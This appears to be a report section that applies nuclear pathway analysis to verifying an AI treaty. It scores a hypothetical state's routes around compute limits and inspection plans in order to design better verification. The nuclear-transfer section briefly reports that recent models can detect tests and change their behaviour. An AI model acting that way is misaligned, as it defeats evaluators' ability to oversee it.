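The analysis assumes that training a good enough base model from scratch takes 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do this in 29 days. The analysis also assumes that further training takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the draft's limit for that stage. That figure is within the range calculated earlier for training on the Claude exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and 200 H100s could do the training in the same time. Nobody knows the true requirements, so one of the tests below divides both figures by ten.

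The Jülich model grades each step from 0 to 3 for difficulty, time and cost, as if there were no inspectors. Fixed bands make it easier for two analysts to arrive at the same grades:

| Grade | Difficulty | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine | Up to 1 month | Up to $10 million |
| 1 | Many groups have done it | 1 to 3 months | $10 million to $100 million |
| 2 | Few groups have done it | 3 to 12 months | $100 million to $1 billion |
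| 3 | No known case | More than a year | More than $1 billion |

The numbers in brackets in the next table are the grades for difficulty, time and cost, in that order. A path's score is the sum of the mean grades of its steps.

| Path | Steps and grades | Score | Attractiveness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Disguise a forbidden training run (2, 0, 0); train further (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 month |
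| Distillation | Download an open-weight model (0, 0, 0); collect a closed model's answers (1, 1, 0); train further on them (2, 0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.75 | 3 months |
| Rented chips | Rent chips abroad through front companies (1, 0, 1); train remotely (2, 0, 0); train further (1, 0, 0) | 1.67 | 0.60 | 2 months |
| Theft | Steal a base model's weights (2, 2, 1); train further (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 5 months |
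| Smuggling | Smuggle in chips (1, 1, 2); build a hidden data centre (1, 2, 1); train secretly (2, 0, 0); train further (1, 0, 0) | 3.67 | 0.27 | 7 months |

The best evidence is for the costs. The Chinese company that bought about 2,400 smuggled H100s paid $50,000 for each, so 10,000 would cost about $500 million. Renting the same number for 29 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. The grades for theft are much less certain. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet stop the most capable states, but whether Merovia is one of them has to be assumed, as does its four months of preparation. Further training gets a higher difficulty grade on the distillation path because Merovia has to raise a weaker model's capability past the end point. On the other paths, it starts with a strong base model and only has to finish training it.

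Smuggling comes last, although it has more published evidence than any other path. Merovia already has ten times as many chips as it needs, so it has little reason to buy more in secret. For a country under export controls with few chips of its own, the order could be quite different. Changing a single score could also alter the middle of the ranking. If an expert gave further training on the distillation path a 3 for difficulty, distillation would tie with rented chips.

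### Two inspection plans

The first plan is chip accounting alone. Inspectors keep a register of AI chips, check a random sample, and compare the hours that declared chips ran with the work their owners reported. Under the wider plan, cloud providers abroad also report their large customers and what the chips are used for, and inspectors check how well approved developers protect their model weights. Neither plan includes a search for hidden data centres.

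The table gives the probability that inspectors miss each step.

| Step | Chip accounting | Wider plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised training run on declared chips | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Further training on declared chips | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Smuggling 10,000 chips | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Building and using a hidden data centre | 1 | 1 |
| Renting chips abroad | 1 | 0.70 |
| Training remotely | 1 | 0.80 |
| Further training remotely | 1 | 0.90 |
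| Stealing weights | 1 | 0.60 |
| Downloading a model and collecting answers | 1 | 1 |

The figure for smuggling starts from the CNAS sampling formula, by which inspectors who check 229 chips in every million have a 90 per cent chance of finding that 10,000 are missing. But some chips may never enter the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If there is an even chance that Merovia's smuggled chips came from such stocks, inspectors have a 45 per cent chance of detecting the smuggling and a 55 per cent chance of missing it.

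*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more optimistic about a register, since evading it would take large-scale smuggling or secret manufacturing. But it warns that a state could combine older, unregistered chips with registered ones to push a training run over the limit.

The probabilities for declared chips depend on how much of the country's computing the work uses. The forbidden run takes 10 per cent of Merovia's chip-time for a month, while further training takes only 0.2 per cent, which is easier to hide among breakdowns and idle hours. The remaining probabilities are guesses. Listner and colleagues called estimating such probabilities for undeclared activities an unsolved task in the nuclear field, even though inspectors there have decades of experience.

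Multiplying the non-detection probabilities of a path's steps gives the non-detection probability for the whole path. A path tempts the state if this probability is above the limit set by the deterrence condition. As in the earlier examples, b is 1, so Merovia would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding on its best path. The calculation omits false alarms.

| Path | Limit | Non-detection, chip accounting | Expected payoff | Non-detection, wider plan | Expected payoff |
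|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| Distillation | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Rented chips | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Theft | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| Smuggling | 0.79 | 0.55 | −0.30 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

Chip accounting alone deters Merovia from using its declared chips and from smuggling. Merovia would then do best to rent chips abroad, which the accounts would not reveal because every chip is where it should be. The wider plan adds two kinds of inspection and also deters renting and theft, but it leaves distillation as attractive as before. Because Merovia can change paths, its best available payoff from cheating falls by only a third, from 0.60 to 0.40.

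Governments could instead try to deter distillation with a heavier penalty. Under the wider plan, the loss from being caught would have to exceed three times what Merovia could gain on its best path.

Deterrence also doesn't guarantee that cheating would fail. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in AI development between two countries and found that a 32 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter a secret advance. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The result depends on Gan's assumed payoffs, just as Merovia's limits depend on b. Governments that fear even one success would want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

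### Testing the ranking

The first test ranks the paths by time alone, leaving out difficulty and cost. Rented chips and distillation swap places, because Merovia can rent chips and finish a run within two months but needs three for distillation. The other paths keep their ranks. If attractiveness is the shortest path's time divided by each path's own time, the wider plan still deters the same four paths. Under chip accounting alone, theft changes from tempting to deterred, because its non-detection probability of 0.80 is just below the new limit of 0.83.

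The second test assumes that detections are fully correlated, so inspectors who miss the step they are most likely to catch also miss every other step. A path's non-detection probability is then that of its most detectable step. It rises from 0.48 to 0.60 for declared chips and from 0.50 to 0.70 for rented chips. Both exceed their limits, so the wider plan no longer deters the state from taking either path. Full correlation is quite plausible for rented chips, because the same provider would see the rental and both stages of training. A provider that accepted a false identity at the start might not question anything that followed.

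Cutting the compute requirement tenfold weakens detection the most. Training a base model then takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 29 days. Further training takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, which Merovia could perform in 36 days on 16 H100s. That is the largest group the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, so inspectors would have no chance of seeing this stage.

Smuggling's score falls from 3.67 to 2.00, the same as theft's, because Merovia needs fewer chips and could put them in an existing building. The score for rented chips falls to 1.33, the same as distillation's, and declared chips still rank first.

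Inspectors also become much more likely to miss what is left:

- The forbidden run now takes only 1 per cent of Merovia's chip-time for a month, so the probability of missing it rises to 0.9.
- The sample that had a 90 per cent chance of finding 10,000 missing chips has about a 20 per cent chance of finding 1,000. If there is still an even chance that the chips were never registered, inspectors miss the smuggling with a probability of 0.9.
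- Merovia could divide a rental of 1,000 chips among several providers. If inspectors miss both the rental and the remote training with a probability of 0.9, the figure for the path is 0.81.

With those figures, the wider plan deters only theft. The table shows its results in every test.

| Path | Main analysis | Time alone | Correlated detection | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Deterred | Deterred | Tempting | Tempting |
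| Distillation | Tempting | Tempting | Tempting | Tempting |
| Rented chips | Deterred | Deterred | Tempting | Tempting |
| Theft | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred |
| Smuggling | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred | Tempting |

Three results therefore hold. Merovia's declared chips are always its most attractive path before inspections, distillation is always tempting under the wider plan, and the wider plan always deters theft. The theft result is less secure because it assumes that the thief gets only a base model. If Merovia stole a finished model, the path would end there, with a score of 1.67 and a limit of 0.63. The checks would miss the theft with a probability of 0.60, just under that limit, so theft might not be deterred if the checks worked even slightly less well than estimated.

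Searching for hidden data centres would not make the wider plan work after the cut. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably identify sites above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, though the sample contained only four that small.

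The timing of the cut is very uncertain. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, roughly three to 60 times a year, a tenfold fall takes between seven months and just over two years. An agreement that restricted research could slow that progress, but inspectors who left their plan for Merovia unchanged for three years would probably be relying on results that no longer held.

### Replacing the five-year cut-off

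Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, describe the IAEA's old five-year test as a screening criterion, meant to exclude options that would take too long to deserve more work. It is useful in the nuclear field because some states would need much longer than five years to build the plants. Merovia's slowest path takes seven months, so all five of its paths pass the test and would also fall in the shortest of the IAEA's newer time bands, two years or less. Neither the test nor the bands would help analysts decide which path to worry about first.

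On such short paths, someone must be able to act before the state finishes. Gan applies a similar condition to a pause between a leading country and a follower. Detecting a secret advance and responding to it must take less time than the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would be in time at the start but too late a year later. A fixed deadline for detection therefore fails even if neither country's models improve.

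A similar test for acquisition paths, proposed here for the first time, uses a reaction margin:

reaction margin = time left − time to detect − time to respond

The time left runs from when the state begins its first detectable step until it completes the path. If the margin is negative, the state will have the model before anyone can stop it. This is worse than failing to stop plutonium production in time, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and take it away. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that once other countries know a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

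The table applies the test to the wider plan. It assumes that inspectors detect most steps within a month and missing chips within three months, and that governments then take two months to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out.

| Path | Time left | Time to detect | Time to respond | Reaction margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | −2 months |
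| Distillation | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | −2 months |
| Rented chips | 2 months | 1 month | 2 months | −1 month |
| Theft | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | −2 months |
| Smuggling | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |

The time left after the first detectable step can be much shorter than the whole path. Merovia needs five months for theft, but it spends the first four preparing in ways that inspectors cannot detect under the plan. On the distillation path, nobody reports the collection of answers, so the first step that inspectors might notice is further training in the last month. If the companies that run the closed models reported suspicious customers within two weeks, inspectors would have three months left and the margin would rise to half a month.

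Unlike the five-year cut-off, the test distinguishes between the paths, because only smuggling leaves governments time to react. Its results also change with technology. If the compute requirement falls tenfold, smuggling takes three months and its margin drops from plus two months to minus two. If governments need six months to respond instead of two, no path has a positive margin, even in the main analysis.

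The test also shows where a faster response would help. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored data centre could cut power to every chip from a single point. If inspectors checked Merovia's accounts every week and could have the power cut within another week, they would have half a month to spare on the declared-chips path. A cloud provider could suspend a customer just as quickly. Developers have to prevent the theft of a finished model, because that path is complete as soon as the file arrives and no response would be fast enough.

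Analysts still need a way to leave out remote possibilities. They could set a path aside if a state starting today could not finish it within the time until their next review plus the time needed to detect and respond. With yearly reviews, three months for detection and two for response, the limit is 17 months. All five of Merovia's paths stay in the analysis. Building an advanced chip industry from nothing would surely take longer than 17 months, so analysts would leave it out until the next review.

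This replacement is more sensitive to errors in completion time, which Renda and colleagues consider the hardest part of a path analysis to estimate. A two-month error hardly matters against a five-year limit, but no margin in the table is larger than two months. Response time is even harder to judge, since it depends on politics as much as on technology. Analysts should therefore calculate the margins for several response times and treat any path with a margin close to zero as one they cannot stop.

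### Turning the results into technical objectives

Applied to Merovia, the factors that the IAEA uses to prioritise technical objectives suggest this order:

1. **Detect undeclared use of declared chips.** This covers Merovia's most attractive path and the further training on two others. It also has the least room for error, with a non-detection probability of 0.48 against a limit of 0.50.
2. **Detect large-scale collection of a closed model's answers.** Neither plan includes this, and distillation is the one path that tempts Merovia in every test.
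3. **Detect forbidden training by remote customers.** Without it, renting chips is Merovia's best option.
4. **Detect the removal of weights from approved developers.** Falling compute requirements do not weaken this objective, but inspectors are unlikely to get the weights back, so most of the effort should go into security.
5. **Detect missing chips and undeclared data centres.** Smuggling is slow and unattractive to Merovia for now. This objective should move up the list if the compute requirement falls.

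Pursuing the second objective would change the result. If model companies had a 40 per cent chance of detecting the collection of answers, the non-detection probability for distillation would fall from 0.80 to 0.48, below its limit of 0.57. Inspectors would then deter the state from taking any of the five paths in the main analysis. A 40 per cent chance may be achievable, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both detected large campaigns, but nobody knows how many they missed.

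Further training does not belong at the top of the list, even though it is a step on all five paths, because it is the easiest step to hide and so of little use to inspectors. Reprocessing is likewise a step on every path to plutonium, but a reprocessing plant is a heavily shielded chemical works, which is hard to hide. Merovia needs only 200 chips for a month of further training, and after a tenfold fall in the compute required it could use 16 that nobody monitors.

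The kind of evidence available matters too. As Renda and colleagues explain, the IAEA's physical model sorts indicators into three classes. A strong indicator appears whenever the activity occurs and only then. A medium one always accompanies the activity but can have other causes, and a weak one may or may not be connected with it. None of Merovia's paths has a strong indicator. Heavy use of chips is a medium indicator of a training run, because nobody can train a large model without it but plenty of lawful work also needs it. Thousands of linked accounts used to query a closed model are only a weak indicator of distillation, since a state could instead buy recorded answers from a data vendor.

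The IAEA tries to find more than one measure for each technical objective, so that it can compare costs and choose between them. Merovia's inspectors would have another reason to find several. If they combined chip-hour accounts with interviews and a channel for whistleblowers, a mistake in the accounts would be less likely to make them miss the whole path. This would reduce the correlation that undid the wider plan in the second test.

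### Where published proposals leave gaps

Four published studies describe verification measures in enough detail to compare with Merovia's paths. Three appeared earlier in this report: *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The fourth is *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It concludes that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

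All four proposals concentrate on chips and data centres, so they cover declared chips and smuggling best. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the hardware measures in eight proposals, including these, and found that all four include on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection. They think inspectors with constant access, cameras, network measurements and the power to shut a site down could prevent violations involving declared chips, a more confident assessment than the one in the Merovia analysis. Merovia's inspectors only check accounts, so the 0.60 probability of missing a disguised run may be far too high for the regime they describe.

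The table shows how the four studies treat the other paths.

| Study | Rented chips | Theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Inspections where the chips are, but no customer checks | Not one of its two target violations | Not one of its two target violations |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Audits of chip activity, but no customer checks | Lists weight security as work to start early | Evaluations could reveal a declared model's abilities |
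| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Checks on large-scale chip use, but no customer checks | Whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence might reveal it | Could examine declared data, but covers only large-scale computing |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computing, but no customer checks | Includes a model registry and fingerprints | Lists it among open challenges for model evaluation |

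Inspections only partly cover rented chips. If the country hosting the data centre has joined the agreement, inspectors there could notice a forbidden run, but they would still need to know who ordered it. In the four studies, Koopmanschap and Barten found neither customer checks by computing providers nor limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement, although some of the other proposals they compared include one or the other. American export rules go further on this point than the four studies, with the licensing requirement that took effect in November 2026.

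Theft gets more attention, but mostly as a security problem that developers should solve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights inside closely monitored data centres so that inspectors can watch how people use a model. MIRI's *Summary* of that paper adds that monitoring every copy may be possible if a small number of data centres can keep the weights secure. Such measures would meet much of the wider plan's needs, but an agreement would still have to specify who inspects a developer's security and what happens when a developer reports a theft.

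The four studies cover distillation least. Collecting the answers requires few chips, and the further training is small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with thousands of chips running for months, while Merovia would use 200 for one month. Harack and colleagues come closer because they assume that training can be spread over many small sites and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Their approach should therefore remain more effective than the others if the compute requirement falls. But even perfect accounting of Merovia's own chips would reveal only the last step of the path. The earlier evidence is in the customer records of the companies that run the closed models, and none of the four studies makes regular reporting from those records a central part of its plan.

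## Where the transfer from nuclear material to AI fails

The Merovia analysis used the nuclear method almost unchanged, replacing the nuclear steps with AI ones. Some of its weakest results come from assumptions that nuclear analysts rarely need to state, because they hold for uranium and plutonium. Several of these assumptions are false for AI, and others hold only for chips.

### A copied file leaves no shortage

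Uranium and plutonium do not vanish. Apart from what a reactor transforms, which engineers can calculate, every kilogram that enters a plant is either still there or has left. Inspectors can therefore draw up a balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity. The method has limits even for plutonium. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent also comes to 8 kg. But inspectors can reduce the error with better instruments, and the balance can show a loss however the state removed the material. The IAEA told its Board in 2014 that this accounting would remain at the core of safeguards, even as it tailored its plans to individual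 states.

For model weights, the material balance always comes to zero, because a developer that secretly sends a copy to a foreign government still has its own copy at the end of the year.

Copying also removes a limit on supply. A state that gives an ally 25 kg of uranium-235 has that much less for itself, but it can share model weights and keep its own copy, and the ally can share them again. Nuclear analysts can judge a state's chances of importing material by looking at the few countries able to spare any. In an AI version, once one state had completed a path, analysts would have to add a possible gift or sale from that state to every other state's map.

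Inspectors can count chips instead, which is the usual reply to this problem. A chip can't be in two places, so material accounting works for chips as it does for plutonium. This helps with paths that need many chips but does little about theft of the weights. In Merovia, chip accounting alone gave inspectors no chance of noticing such a theft.

Inspectors can count chip-hours too, since a chip can't run two full-time jobs in the same hour. Merovia's 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the work and idle hours in its records should add up to that total. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. However, the auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is calculating.

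However, a chip-hour leaves nothing to measure once it has passed. Inspectors who miss a visit to a plutonium store can weigh the stock next time, but if they miss a month at a data centre, they have to rely on its records.

An AI inspectorate could monitor all the data leaving a site to detect transfers of model weights. The IAEA already uses seals and cameras, and at the end of 2013 it had 278 surveillance and radiation-monitoring systems sending data to its headquarters from 123 facilities. But in a nuclear plant these devices support the material accounts, so if a camera fails, inspectors can measure the material again. Weights have no such accounts, so if inspectors missed one transfer, they could not discover it later by checking the weights still at the site.

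### Permitted and forbidden work on the same machines

Nuclear equipment also has both permitted and forbidden uses. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to 4.5 per cent, the level used in fuel at Iran's Bushehr power plant, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. Inspectors can distinguish the two because the products differ in enrichment, which can be measured in a sample or in particles on a cloth wiped over a pipe. A plant declared for reactor fuel has no innocent reason to contain uranium at 90 per cent. Reprocessing also leaves traces, such as radioactive krypton gas, that an ordinary chemical works does not produce.

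AI training produces a file of numbers, and a dangerous model's file looks much like a harmless one's, so inspectors would have to run the model and test it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. Inspectors do not face this problem when they measure uranium enrichment.

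A compute limit avoids part of the problem, because permitted and forbidden training then differ in how much compute they use. Inspectors need to know how many operations went into each model, and instruments could help measure this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for a meter inside the chip.

| Design | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Inspectors read the counts of operations and data transfers that an H100 already keeps | Needs the least new hardware | Operators can reach the counters through the chip's firmware |
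| Many small blocks | Thousands of security blocks each allow a set amount of work, then need a new licence | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | The blocks are exposed across the chip's surface |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything entering and leaving the chip | One enclosure is easier to protect | One successful attack defeats it, and its effect on speed is unknown |

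The difficulty is protecting a meter from a government that owns the chip and has years to study it. There is enough space on the chip, since ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each come to 400 million, half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The study argues that the meter needs only to show signs of tampering, as IAEA equipment does, rather than be impossible to break. That standard is more realistic, but someone must still inspect the chip in person.

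Even if meters measured compute perfectly, a state could split up a training run to hide it. It could report 10²⁴ FLOP of training as 200 unrelated jobs of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The total would be correct, and the only false claim would be that the jobs were unrelated.

The IAEA's "mailbox" declarations could help. Some nuclear operators send the agency these time-stamped electronic records, which they can't take back, and inspectors check a random selection. A data centre could likewise file a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of every job. It would also have to show where each job's starting weights came from, because even a small change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors could then re-run a random sample of the jobs. As with missing chips, a few hundred checks would probably catch a developer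 that had falsified 1 per cent of its entries, provided that re-running a false entry always exposed it.

These checks would need little computing power, but inspectors would need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why this matters. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can check it from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, inspectors have to enter a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two. Large clusters are easy to find, but an inspector who learns how the chips are connected and used also learns how quickly a country could mobilise them and which sites do military work.

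Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. As analysis improves, a rival can infer more from the same records, so the inspected state provides fewer of them. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying and demands more access. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and that lets the state check what information left the site. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers this approach unproven against a government.

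A similar dispute limited the first nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the most intrusive checks. An AI treaty could likewise ban the largest training runs but leave out distillation and small clusters.

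### Loops in the map

A nuclear path runs in one direction, from ore to metal, and having the metal does not speed up mining or enrichment. The nearest exception is a breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it uses. But doubling the stock this way takes a decade or more, and a state with enough plutonium to start a breeder already has enough for a bomb.

A capable AI model can speed up many of the steps that produced it. It can choose experiments, write training problems, improve the software that runs on the chips, or look for weaknesses in a rival's network. A realistic AI map would therefore have arrows leading back from the trained models to earlier steps.

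The Jülich ranking can't represent the benefit of such a loop. Suppose a state could reach the end point directly in 12 months. It could instead spend three months improving a model it already has, then use that model to do the 12 months of work in six, and finish after nine. Because each step's grade is fixed and never below zero, the extra step means this route can never score better than the direct path, although it is quicker.

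Analysts could grade the steps again for each level of model the state might have. With 11 steps and five levels, they would need 55 sets of grades instead of 11, most of them for situations that nobody has observed.

Time estimates change too. Suppose the remaining research would take W months at today's speed, and the speed of research doubles every d months. The time needed is:

t = d × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / d)

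The table uses 24 months of remaining research.

| Time for research speed to double | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| It never doubles | 24 months |
| 12 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 11.5 months |
| 3 months | 8 months |

These rates are illustrative. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is evidence of only one doubling. The supply of chips also limits how much research can speed up. If half of the 24 months consisted of training runs on a fixed number of chips, the work would take at least 12 months, no matter how quickly the models did the rest.

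Inspectors could therefore plan for the shortest time that a state's chips would allow and ignore other sources of delay, much as the IAEA's old manual assumed that any state might be able to process stolen material. This would be safer than predicting how fast research will go, but inspectors would still need to revise the estimate often, because better training methods would also shorten the time the chips allow.

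Some changes in AI could happen too quickly for any schedule of inspections to catch. In the nuclear field, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to make a weapon once it had decided to, and Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's at around a year. In AI, Brundage thinks some small but important change might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous work may still take months. A company might, for example, switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Only equipment that runs continuously could detect this. Brundage hopes AI auditors can help, but thinks nobody yet knows which risks they could handle.

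### Whose paths inspectors would map

The IAEA does not map whole-state paths in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which matters little because they already have the weapons. Their agreements allow them to withdraw some material from safeguards. The IAEA uses additional protocols there partly to gather information that could strengthen its conclusions about other countries.

The IAEA also suspends many of the detailed rules for countries with little or no nuclear activity, under an arrangement called a small quantities protocol. In July 2014, 95 countries had such a protocol.

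An AI agreement could not safely copy either exception. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries and would probably be the first to reach a forbidden capability, so analysing only a few chosen sites would miss the most important paths. Countries with few chips would matter too, because a state needs only a small cluster to use a stolen model or distil one.

The United States and China would also be the main powers behind any inspectorate, and both have a veto in the UN Security Council. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the two countries would jointly approve training runs. This would give each a direct check on the other, but it would also let either block the other's lawful research.

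Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the two countries warn each other about large training runs without limiting capability. A joint technical body would receive reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Daley acknowledges that this works only if neither side expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. A country that expected to win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

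Belfield would start with national regulation, which an international agency would then check. Making chip imports depend on those checks would give countries that need the imports a strong incentive to comply. The incentive would be much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and for China as its own industry improves.

These proposals would apply to private companies through national law, as nuclear safeguards do. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, which would have to report planned training runs, large data centres, security measures and the results of safety tests. Daley would also require cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, developers' voluntary commitments are now the main mechanism governing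 the most capable systems, so an agreement would have to turn many of them into law.

Even with a law, an AI inspectorate would have to decide whose acquisition paths to map. A company might have its researchers in one country, rent chips in a second and sell its model in a third. Separate analyses of the three countries could each find only part of a path. A company might also break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the government would then submit an inaccurate declaration in good faith. Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect cheating by states and leave protection against theft mainly to national authorities. An AI inspectorate would need to map the paths open to each leading developer as well as each state.

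### Iran and the limits of access

Inspectors can know which paths are open to a state but be unable to check whether it is taking them. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) cites an IAEA figure of 440.9 kg for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran would need only a short further step to enrich it to weapons grade.

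On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States later joined the strikes, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and has since allowed some inspections at undamaged sites but none at the bombed ones.

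Inspectors should normally check uranium this highly enriched every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In June it had admitted that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Its only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

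An analyst can easily draw the most worrying path, in which Iran moves the uranium to a plant that inspectors have never seen, enriches it further and converts it to metal. The analysis can't show whether Iran has done any of this, and the IAEA can't force Iran to let inspectors in to find out.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the resolution. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions.

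In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation" at a Security Council meeting (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack it again. At the end of November, Iran again rejected the demands for inspections and called for condemnation of the US-Israeli strikes (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

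The delay would be far more serious in an AI case. Almost 15 months passed between the Board's finding in June 2025 and its report to the Security Council. The Merovia analysis allowed governments two months to respond, and even the slowest path it mapped took only seven months. Israel responded with military force within a day of the Board's finding, but inspectors lost almost all their access after the war.

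The bombing may also make other states less willing to declare their sites. Diplomats believe that the Isfahan plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. It is unclear whether Iran's declaration made any difference to the attackers, but another government might decide that telling inspectors where a site is would be dangerous. A large data centre would be an easy target too. If states hid data centres for protection, an undeclared site would be weaker evidence of forbidden training, and inspectors would have more hidden sites to look for.

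If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the stock they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg, although some of it may be hard to reach. After a similar gap in inspections at a data centre, they could count the chips but could not show that nobody had copied a model. In 17 months, 1,000 H100s could have completed 17 training runs at the draft treaty's ceiling.

### Two readings of an "IAEA for AI"

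*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gave the sceptical reading before the war. The IAEA can investigate and report, but it relies on the Security Council and powerful governments to act. Its reports on Iran's earlier secret work led to sanctions, negotiations and the 2015 deal, from which the United States withdrew in 2018.

Stronger inspection rights have not solved this problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can launch a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but stricter measures were blocked in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation did not open an official investigation. An AI agency would face the same problem whenever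 the suspect was the United States, China or a close ally of either.

Wasil still thinks such an agency could be useful. International inspectors gave governments trusted information about Iran in the 2000s. An AI agreement could also succeed without lasting forever, by giving researchers a few decades to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

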